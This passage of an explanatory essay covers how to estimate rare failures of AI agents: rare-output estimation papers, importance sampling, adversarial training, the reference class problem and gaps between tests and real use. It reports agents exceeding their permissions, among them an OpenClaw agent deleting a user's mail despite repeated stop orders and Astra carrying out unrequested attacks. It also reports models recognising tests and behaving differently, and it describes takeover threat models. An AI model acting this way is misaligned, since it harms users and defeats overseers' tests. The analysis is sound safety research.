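That limitation may matter more for agents built on language models. A weaker agent than the one at PocketOS might have stopped at the credential mismatch instead of looking for a token, and a predictor trained on the weaker agent's failures would not have learned to flag the situation.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Language models are harder to search because a tester can't adjust text by small amounts, the way they can adjust the angle of a joint. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem, called low probability estimation. The tester has a model and an exact description of how its inputs are drawn, and must estimate the chance of an output too rare to show up in a random sample of practical size.

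Wu and Hilton used small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code and Spanish words. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs per target, so few that random sampling would almost always find nothing.

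Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target. One calculated how much each possible token in each position tended to raise the target's score, and drew the helpful tokens more often. The other took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. Both weighted the inputs that succeeded by how likely they were in the original distribution.

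The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the target. Recombination can therefore give an estimate even if no known input produces the target. But it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

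The search methods were the most accurate. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, and recombination by a factor of about 9. Giving the same answer for every target would have been off by a factor of about 14, and the bell curve was barely better than that.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue that researchers need methods that do not depend on search, because search must fail in some cases. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate the string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

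### The same contest without the answers

The search methods often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester would not have those probabilities, since they are what the tester is trying to estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. It used the same models, kinds of input and range of probabilities, but its scoring rule gives a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero. The rule can penalise underestimates and overestimates about equally, or underestimates more.

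They also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations, keeps roughly the 40 per cent that come closest to producing the target, and copies those until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, without letting any fall below the level already reached, and repeats the process until enough of them produce the target. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round, so keeping 40 per cent in each of 15 rounds would give about one in a million.

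The table shows average results for the four-layer model. Lower is better throughout, but scores in different columns are not comparable.

| Method | Typical error after adjustment (Wu and Hilton) | Score with roughly equal penalties (Parulekar and Liu) | Score with underestimates penalised more (Parulekar and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, token by token | factor of 7 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Search, random walk | factor of 5 | 380 | 279,000 |
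| Recombined activations | factor of 9 | 47 | 857 |
| Staged activations | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, the ranking reversed. The search methods did worst on average because they often returned zero for tokens that the models sometimes produced. There were exceptions, such as one kind of input on the two-layer model, for which the token-by-token search was the best method. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the recombination method, so its scores are better than in the original version.

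When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did best on all three when underestimates were penalized more. Someone deciding whether to let an agent delete databases might well prefer recombination, because an underestimate could lead to lost data, while an overestimate would cause only some inconvenience.

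Both methods still made large errors. In a follow-up test, the standard deviation of the staged method's errors ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten across ten combinations of model and input, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. For recombination, the range was a factor of 4 to about 60. The test was somewhat biased against the staged method, because in three of the combinations Parulekar and Liu had added targets that it had badly underestimated. When they ran either method five times on the same target, it gave nearly the same answer each time, so a tester can't detect these errors by repeating the estimate.

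The staged method's worst errors seem to come from its assumption about how extreme activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu tried different assumptions on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs. The estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 11 targets when they assumed a bell curve, but for only one when they assumed a distribution that allows more extreme values. The tester has to choose the distribution largely from ordinary activations, which provide little evidence about extreme ones.

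Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain for the rarest targets, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the least reliable values, the staged method no longer consistently beat recombination with roughly equal penalties, though it still did better on the rarest of the remaining targets. They do not claim that their results carry over to large models or realistic prompts. The experiments also concern a single token, while an agent's mistaken deletion results from many tokens and tool calls.

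### Searching through answers to one request

In those experiments, the input was random and the model always output its highest-scoring token. In an April 2026 paper, Angell and colleagues instead fix the request and use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a sampled answer is harmful.

They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that is less inclined to refuse. A judge model decides which answers are harmful. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Pernice and Aranguri also use a second model, but they extrapolate a failure rate instead of weighting individual answers.

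The copy must not differ too much from the original. A heavily altered copy produces many harmful answers, but if the original would almost never produce those answers, the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. For each model, they chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all the requests.

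They tested five open models with about one billion to 14 billion parameters: two Llama models, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They found similar reductions for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and the reductions were larger for rarer faults.

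Angell and colleagues present the errors in charts and give no overall figure. Most of their estimates from 1,000 samples are close to those from 10,000 direct samples. But they left out every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, including most of those for Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 direct samples. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, where direct sampling finds about ten harmful answers, the direct estimate could be off by a factor of nearly two.

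Rewording the requests provides some indirect evidence. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request that were not meant to trick the model under test, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from five in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst version. They then sampled answers directly for 100 requests. With 100 samples per wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the versions with the highest estimates. The method can therefore identify dangerous wordings, even if its lowest estimates are unreliable.

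Applying this to agents would be harder. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering, and they needed access to the models' parameters. They give a formula for longer interactions that multiplies the weights of successive responses, but they have not tested it. If the altered copy were 10 per cent more likely than the original to take each of 100 steps in a run, the run's weight would be about 1 in 14,000. Small differences compound, so a few runs with unusually large weights could dominate the estimate.

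### Training on the failures

Once a search has found failures, a developer can train the model on them, which is called adversarial training. Wu and Hilton point out that adversarial training is closely related to estimating the probability of failure. If a developer estimates that probability with importance sampling and trains the model to lower the estimate, this amounts to finding inputs on which the model fails and training on them.

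In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to use adversarial training to make a highly reliable classifier for blocking story continuations in which someone was injured. Contractors wrote injuries that they hoped the classifier would miss, some using a software tool that suggested changes, and the researchers trained the classifier on the ones it missed. Contractors then took about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. However, a classifier that a person can defeat in under an hour is still far less reliable than it would need to be for an action that decides the outcome.

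Wu and Hilton report that when a model is trained on the failures one search method finds, its robustness generally transfers poorly to failures found by other methods. Researchers have since developed latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations directly until it misbehaves and then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. This can work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. However, a disturbed activation may not correspond to any input the model could receive, so some of the training may target failures that could never happen.

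A model can also learn to handle the cases it was trained on while keeping the underlying fault. Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by rerunning the starting poses from which their humanoid agents had fallen during training. This found no failures for one of the five agents, although that agent still fell from other poses.

For the same reason, a search is no longer a useful test once a developer has trained on its results. If training stops the deletion agent from failing on duplicate names, the tester's estimate drops from one in a million to zero. The true failure probability drops only from 11 to 10 in a million, because the agent still deletes volumes that contain their own backups.

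### What a failed search is worth

Finding a failure proves that a system can fail, even if its ordinary performance looks superb, as an attack on Go programs has shown. It is much harder to interpret a search that finds nothing, because the system may be safe or the tester may have looked in the wrong places. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the search methods often found nothing even though failure was possible.

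Defenders of weighted searches can reply that a search that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the deletion agent handles all 1,000 jobs with duplicate names correctly. By the rule of three, its failure probability on such jobs is at most 0.3 per cent. Such jobs make up one in 100,000, so duplicate names cause a failure in at most 3 in 100 million jobs overall. Random testing would need 100 million trials without a failure to establish the same limit.

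This is a strong result, but it covers only one kind of failure. It doesn't establish an upper limit on how often the agent deletes a volume that also holds that volume's backups, or on how often it fails in ways the tester hasn't thought of. A learned predictor can widen the search to dangers nobody has listed, but only if they resemble failures in its training data. A system that misbehaved deliberately could defeat sampling altogether.

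Testers can get some protection against unforeseen failures by running random trials alongside the search. Uesato and colleagues recommend this partly because the combined test never takes more than about twice as many trials as random testing alone. If the deletion agent also completes 1,000 randomly chosen jobs without a failure, the tester can put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its probability of failure from all causes. The search does not lower this bound, which is 100,000 times as high as the bound for duplicate names.

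## When the tests differ from the real occasion

A clean record on randomly chosen jobs limits the deletion agent's failure probability only for another job chosen at random from the same pool. A company planning a particular deletion knows more about its job than that it comes from this pool. The agent fails in 11 jobs in a million overall, but in one in ten when two volumes have the same name. If the company's volumes share a name, its deletion belongs to both groups of jobs, and each rate is correct for its group.

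The deletion belongs to many other classes too. The agent might fail only once in 1,000 jobs when same-named volumes differ in size, and far more often while a backup is running. The logician John Venn pointed out in the 19th century that every event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A tester faces it when deciding which trials count as trials of this action.

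The usual advice is to take the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics, but narrow classes contain few trials. If only five test jobs involved same-named volumes of different sizes, and all five went well, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 45 per cent. A job may also belong to two narrow classes, neither of which contains the other, when no test job belonged to both. Broad classes have plenty of trials but can mislead. Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, used equipment whose good record came from satellites in Earth orbit.

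### What a probability means for a single occasion

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) reviews the main interpretations of probability and argues that the problem arises for every version that can guide a decision.

Under the frequency interpretation of probability, a failure probability is the share of cases in a class that fail, so a single deletion has one only as a member of some class. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of this view, accepted that an individual person has no probability of dying. A tester who holds this view has to state which class the failure rate describes and argue that the real job belongs to it.

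On the propensity reading, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, whether or not anyone repeats it. This reading suits AI agents unusually well, because an agent in a given state has a definite chance of issuing the delete command, and a tester with a saved copy of that state could rerun it thousands of times. But nobody has that state before the event. The real job will have its own files, error messages and half-finished steps, so the tester has to decide which states to sample. Hájek makes the general point that a propensity depends on the set-up, so someone must still specify which of its features matter.

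The third reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. This avoids reference classes only if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, in which case a tester whose agent has just failed 300 times can still be confident that it will succeed. Hájek calls accounts this permissive "no-theory" theories, because they do not make clear why probability should guide anyone's actions. If the evidence has to constrain the beliefs, the tester must again decide which trials are evidence about this job. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to a proposal that doctors should treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. A tester who uses this reading should therefore write down, before seeing the results, both a prior and the reasons for counting each kind of trial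 as relevant.

Hájek himself proposes treating every probability as conditional. The deletion then has one probability of failure given that the volumes share a name, another given that they also differ in size, and so on, but no unconditional probability of failure. This removes the apparent conflict between 11 in a million and one in ten. He concedes that it does not settle which condition a person should rely on when deciding what to do.

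*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual prediction. A vendor whose agent performs 100,000 deletions a year can check its forecasts separately for volumes that share a name, large volumes and jobs that overlap with a backup, and correct the ones that prove wrong. A company with a single deletion gets only one result, which comes too late to correct the forecast for that deletion.

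### How much worse the failure rate can be in use

A tester can also consider how much the mix of cases in real use differs from the mix in the tests, instead of choosing one class. The tester divides the cases into kinds, and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails on kind x. As before, q(x) is the share of tests of kind x, and p(x) is that kind's share in real use. The failure rate in the tests is the sum of q(x) × f(x) over all kinds, and the failure rate in real use is the sum of p(x) × f(x).

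Each term in the second sum equals the matching term in the first multiplied by p(x)/q(x), the same ratio that serves as a weight in importance sampling. If M is the largest of these ratios, no term can grow by more than a factor of M, so neither can the total:

failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate in the tests

This is reassuring when the differences are modest. If 20 per cent of jobs in use involve large volumes but only 10 per cent of tests do, and no other kind of job is as under-represented in the tests, M is 2. The failure rate in use is then at most twice the rate in the tests, and it is exactly twice only if every failure involves a large volume.

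For a decisive action, M can be very large. An agent might pass all 10,000 tests drawn from a pool in which one case in 100,000 is a decisive deletion. By the rule of three, its failure rate over the whole pool is at most 0.03 per cent. On the real occasion, the case is certain to be a decisive deletion, so p is 1, q is 1/100,000 and M is 100,000. The upper bound on the failure rate there is 100,000 × 0.03 per cent, or 3,000 per cent. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, this bound doesn't rule out any failure rate on the real occasion. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the tests was a decisive deletion.

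| Share of decisive deletions in the test pool | Largest ratio M | Upper bound on failure at a decisive deletion after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | none |

To lower the bound in the last row to 1 per cent, the tester would need 30 million clean tests, about 300 of which would be decisive deletions. Running only 300 clean tests of decisive deletions would give the same bound.

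Test results alone are not enough to determine M, because M depends on what happens in use. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of how evaluations fail, similarly defines a gap between a benchmark score and the competence it is supposed to measure. It warns that estimating this gap normally requires separate measurements of that competence.

The inequality also assumes that the agent's failure probability on each kind of case is the same in the tests as in use. This brings back the reference class problem. If the kinds are broad, such as "deletions", M stays small, but the deletions in use may be harder than those in the tests, and then the inequality need not hold. Dividing the cases more finely makes the assumption safer, but it never lowers M and may raise it. If some kind of case that occurs in use never appears in the tests, M is infinite.

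### Weeks on a test inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, appears to have met a kind of case that her tests of an AI agent did not contain. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox Yue had set up. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

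The agent started deleting mail. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 told it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

Willison quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction". In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once. The summary apparently left out Yue's instruction to wait. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but still did not know whether she had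 missed one.

Accounts also differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number of emails at more than 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Many mail services keep deleted messages for some weeks, so the loss may have been reversible.

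If compaction never occurred in the test inbox, as Yue's account suggests, then none of her tests included a session with compaction, and M was infinite. Further weeks of good behaviour in the small inbox would have given her no evidence about such sessions. A test inbox as large as the real one would probably have exposed the fault, and Yue called her own part a "rookie mistake". But the two inboxes differed in many ways besides size, and she could not have known beforehand which differences mattered.

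The clean record also contributed to the failure by encouraging Yue to hand over the real inbox. People tend to give an agent harder and more important work once it has done well on easy work. Good test results therefore help shift the mix of cases in use away from the mix in the tests.

Compaction happens in the harness, so testing the same model in another harness might not have revealed the fault either. *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* compares six frontier models on four safety benchmarks, with no harness and with several different ones. A harness that split each job among several calls to the model and merged the answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, while two others lowered it by less than one point. Switching the same questions between multiple choice and open-ended answers also changed the score, by about 5 to 20 points.

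### Agents that recognise a test

Yue could have matched the size of her inbox, but a tester can't as easily hide from a model that it is being tested. Models can often distinguish tests from real occasions, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If an agent always recognises a test and acts differently when it does, then real occasions are a kind of case that no test contains, and M is infinite however well everything else matches.

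Evaluation awareness can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that its rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the LessWrong forum, notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. More recently, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast.

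These rates depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6, 39 for GLM 5.1 and 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro in fictional scenarios that threatened the model's goals or continued operation. In the less dramatic tasks of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), frontier models almost never mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

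#### Suspicion that the tester can see, and suspicion that stays hidden

A tester can partly correct for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested by discarding the tests in which the agent voices it. If an agent passes 1,000 tests but voices suspicion in 410 of them, discarding those raises the upper bound on its failure rate only from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. If it voiced suspicion in 99 per cent of them, only ten tests would remain and the bound would be 26 per cent. The remaining tests may also be milder, since an alarming scenario is more likely to look staged.

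This correction fails if the agent recognises a test without saying so in writing. Heidari and colleagues tested for this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using a probe, a simple calculation on a model's activations, to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. At the best layer of every model, the probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark questions. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two measures was below 0.19, which for most of the models is about what a random probe would produce. Reading an agent's reasoning therefore gives little indication of which tests it has internally recognised.

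Some apparent recognition of tests is a response to their format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model scored 0.71 on the same scale, against 0.82 for people. When the researchers varied the exam-like format independently of the conversation's purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and two models that had done fairly well dropped to chance. This is only partly comforting, because an agent that behaves differently in exam-like surroundings still gives misleading test results, even if it doesn't recognise the test.

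#### Whether recognition changes what agents do

The evidence on whether models behave differently when tested is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in several framings and measured how often they complied. Average compliance fell from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real. Models that behaved well only for examiners should have complied more often when told the situation was real, though they may not have believed the prompt. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2 7B.

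Other researchers edit the model's reasoning or activations instead of its instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* summarises their conflicting results. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues, however, found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. According to Bharadwaj, the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that stated awareness of being tested inflates measured safety.

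Part of the disagreement may come from treating all suspicion of being tested alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that a model, Qwen3 32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

Developers have also tried suppressing the activations linked to suspicion and repeating the tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that this reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic adds that suspicion may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would also protect real users,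 and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is. Either way, the test measures an altered model that nobody intends to release.

Nearly all of this work concerns harmful requests or deliberate misconduct, so it is a weak guide to how carefully an agent handles a legitimate deletion. For honest mistakes, the opposite confusion, taking a real task for a test, may matter more. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed its command would affect only staging, where little was at stake. An agent that thinks it is in a test could be careless for the same reason, and no test of how well it behaves when observed would show this.

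### What replays, pilots and simulations leave out

Developers can reduce these differences by replaying real usage, releasing an agent in stages, or building more realistic simulations.

#### Replaying real usage

Replays like those behind Williams and colleagues' forecasts remove many of the differences between tests and use, because their inputs come from real users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also compares Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests from production.

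A replay tests few decisive actions because they are so rare. If one job in 100,000 includes a decisive deletion, the 120,000 coding records that Williams and colleagues used would contain about one. A vendor can test more of them by searching its records for the moments just before a deletion and replaying only those, which lowers M just as adding decisive cases to the test pool does. But the records come from jobs that people gave to the old agent. If people trust the new agent with more, as Yue did after her trial, the replay won't include any of the new work.

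A recording also stops being accurate once the new agent does something the old one did not. If the old agent asked the user a question and the new one runs a command, the recording doesn't contain the command's output. Another model has to make it up, and the replay is a simulation from then on.

#### Releasing in stages

In a pilot, the agent does real work for a few users before it is released to everyone, so its ability to recognise a test matters much less. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Anthropic responded with an internal pilot.

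But employees may know an agent's weaknesses and keep better backups than most customers do. Decisive actions are also rare in a pilot. In 100,000 jobs there would be about one decisive deletion on average, and a 37 per cent chance of none. If there is exactly one and the agent gets it right, the upper bound on its failure probability is still 95 per cent. If the agent gets it wrong, one of the pilot's users suffers the kind of harm the pilot was meant to prevent.

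A company can avoid that harm by having the agent propose each deletion and wait for a person to approve it. The company can then test the agent's judgement on real cases by counting the wrong proposals. But this can't test how the agent will behave once the approval step is gone, or whether it will always wait for approval. Yue had set up her agent to wait for approval, and that arrangement failed.

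#### Simulating the occasion

Testers can simulate as many decisive occasions as they like without harming anyone, but it is difficult to make the simulations convincing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models were recognising its tests, so it built a tool that imitates real deployments, based on Petri, an open-source program for auditing models automatically. Ivanov, who designs tests to resemble production data, found that Petri's realism measures worked well at reducing how often models mention being tested, but the tests were still recognisable when he had models classify the transcripts as tests or real use.

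Adding realistic detail may not stop a model from recognizing a test. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, rather than on how realistic the scenario was. A tester who wants an agent to face an irreversible deletion should therefore first find a believable reason for the deletion to come up, because lifelike emails in the agent's inbox will not make a strange request plausible.

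Simulations can also give conflicting results. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and that Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra did worse than Sol. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

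The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so both results may be correct. A company that wants to know whether Astra will stay within its permissions has to decide which test is more like its own work, and possibly neither is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A simulation also contains only what its builders know about the real system. Crane believed that the token in his files could only add and remove web domains. If he had built a simulated copy of PocketOS based on that belief, the simulated Railway would have rejected the delete command, and the agent would have passed the test.

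## Whether earlier attempts can prepare for the first decisive one

If a simulation leaves out a danger its builders don't know about, they usually learn of it when something goes wrong, and they can include it next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody will get this chance with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the first serious failure would kill everyone. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) makes the case mainly through three historical examples. The argument has three premises:

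- Some undertakings allow no second attempt after a large enough failure.
- The decisive occasion is new in ways that earlier attempts did not reveal.
- The means of correcting mistakes can fail too.

If all three hold, success on attempts where failure was recoverable does not establish success on the one where it isn't. This is true even if parts of the undertaking allow retries. The founders of a shoe company can redesign their shoe many times, but the company is finished once its money runs out.

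### An update that ended all updates

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Engineers couldn't repair it in person, but they could send it new software by radio. The lander was programmed to keep working until December 1994, according to *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission.

By January 1982, three of the Viking 1 lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity, as Mudgway (1983) recounts in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*. Experts reviewed the problem in August, and controllers sent the lander commands to charge and discharge the batteries in a new way. The lander stopped responding after one of these transmissions. NASA dates the loss to 11 November 1982 and attributes it to a faulty command.

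Yudkowsky writes that the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which then no longer faced the orbiter. The second claim is mistaken, because controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980 and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. The details in Mudgway's report make the example stronger. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so all communication depended on one stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth. If an update damaged that program, engineers could not send another to repair it.

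Controllers tried for four months to regain contact with Viking Lander 1, using commands based on studies of what might have gone wrong. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) describes one last hope, a program in the lander that would start transmitting without a command from Earth, but they never regained contact.

According to Mudgway, ground stations scheduled 72 sessions with the lander between 1980 and October 1982 and received good data in 65 of them. Controllers could try again after a bad session, so the seven failures did not show what would happen if a command damaged the pointing program.

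NASA later lost another spacecraft in a similar way. In June 2006, staff sent Mars Global Surveyor a faulty update, which set off a chain of events that drained its battery that November. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that staff had followed the standard procedures, which were not good enough to catch the error.

Yudkowsky accepts that updates can help, and compares them to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. Viking 1 supports his premise about correction, but it is not an example of a first attempt going wrong, because it was lost after six years of operation.

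### Eleven months that no test reproduced

Yudkowsky supports the premise about novelty with Mars Observer, the spacecraft whose equipment had worked in Earth orbit. By his account, it cost $813 million, and NASA lost contact with it in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over 11 months of weightlessness, and caused an explosion when NASA started using the propulsion system again.

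Engineers could test a probe in a vacuum chamber and spin it in a centrifuge to imitate the launch, but they could not reproduce a vacuum, weightlessness and an 11-month wait together. They had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics and chemistry very well, but they did not foresee the leak. One commenter on the post points out that more work on the faulty part could have saved the mission, but nobody knew beforehand which part needed it.

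Yudkowsky argues that the gap between tests and the real occasion will be much wider for superintelligence, because researchers understand the inside of AI models far less well than NASA understood space. He also argues that part of the gap is unavoidable, because people can survive a failed test only if the AI lacks the ability to kill everyone, and that ability is what makes the real occasion dangerous. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a thief might well return the ten dollars and wait for the billion.

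The comparison works only for an AI that would behave differently if it had the power to take over. If its behaviour does not depend on that power, a test that doesn't give it the power can still be informative. But researchers would need a way to tell which kind of AI they have, and an AI's ability to recognise tests makes that harder.

### The lessons of the previous war

France started building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. In Yudkowsky's account, French commanders had learned from the First World War and prepared for another war like it. They left a gap at the forested Ardennes because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, enough time to bring up French troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly enough to win, and by then it was too late for France to extend the line.

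A commenter drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux objected that this misrepresents the purpose of the Maginot Line, which France built to force the German army into a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium. The line did so, but the French army lost the battle. Yudkowsky replied that war games had revealed the weakness that lost France the war, and that the high command had ignored it.

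His reply weakens the case as support for the premise about novelty. If war games had revealed the danger, a harmless test had worked and the commanders failed to act on its result. The example still shows that a country may get no second attempt. But another commenter notes that Germany also had only one attempt at its plan and succeeded, so having one attempt makes failure more serious but does not by itself make it likely.

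### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano, who defined the low-stakes condition, agrees that people must get alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend) right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he disputes the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with the first claim. Researchers already have small models of the failures they fear, and they can study how an AI might deceive its developers before any AI is capable of taking over. Christiano also doubts that alignment will have to survive one drastic leap from weak to strong AI, because developers can keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable.

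Christiano concedes that experiments may not be enough to make people solve alignment. Engineers usually settle disagreements by seeing what fails, but companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nothing will then force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

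Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people can learn nothing from earlier AI. He writes that NASA did learn from earlier probes, and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but that people "had not learned enough". A commenter who defends him compares the dispute to someone asking whether this month's paintings will sell for enough to cover the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer the question. Yudkowsky also argues that gradual change may not leave time to learn. The German army, for example, crossed the border one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its forts between the first battalion and the second.

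Engineers can learn a great deal from earlier attempts and still fail at the decisive one. Suppose a project has ten hidden faults, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of ruining the decisive attempt. Without any tests, the chance of success is about 0.1 per cent. If engineers find and repair five of the faults, it rises to 3 per cent, and if they repair nine, to 50 per cent. A project that started with only two such faults would reach 50 per cent after a single repair. The chance of success depends on how many faults stay hidden until the decisive attempt and how dangerous each one is.

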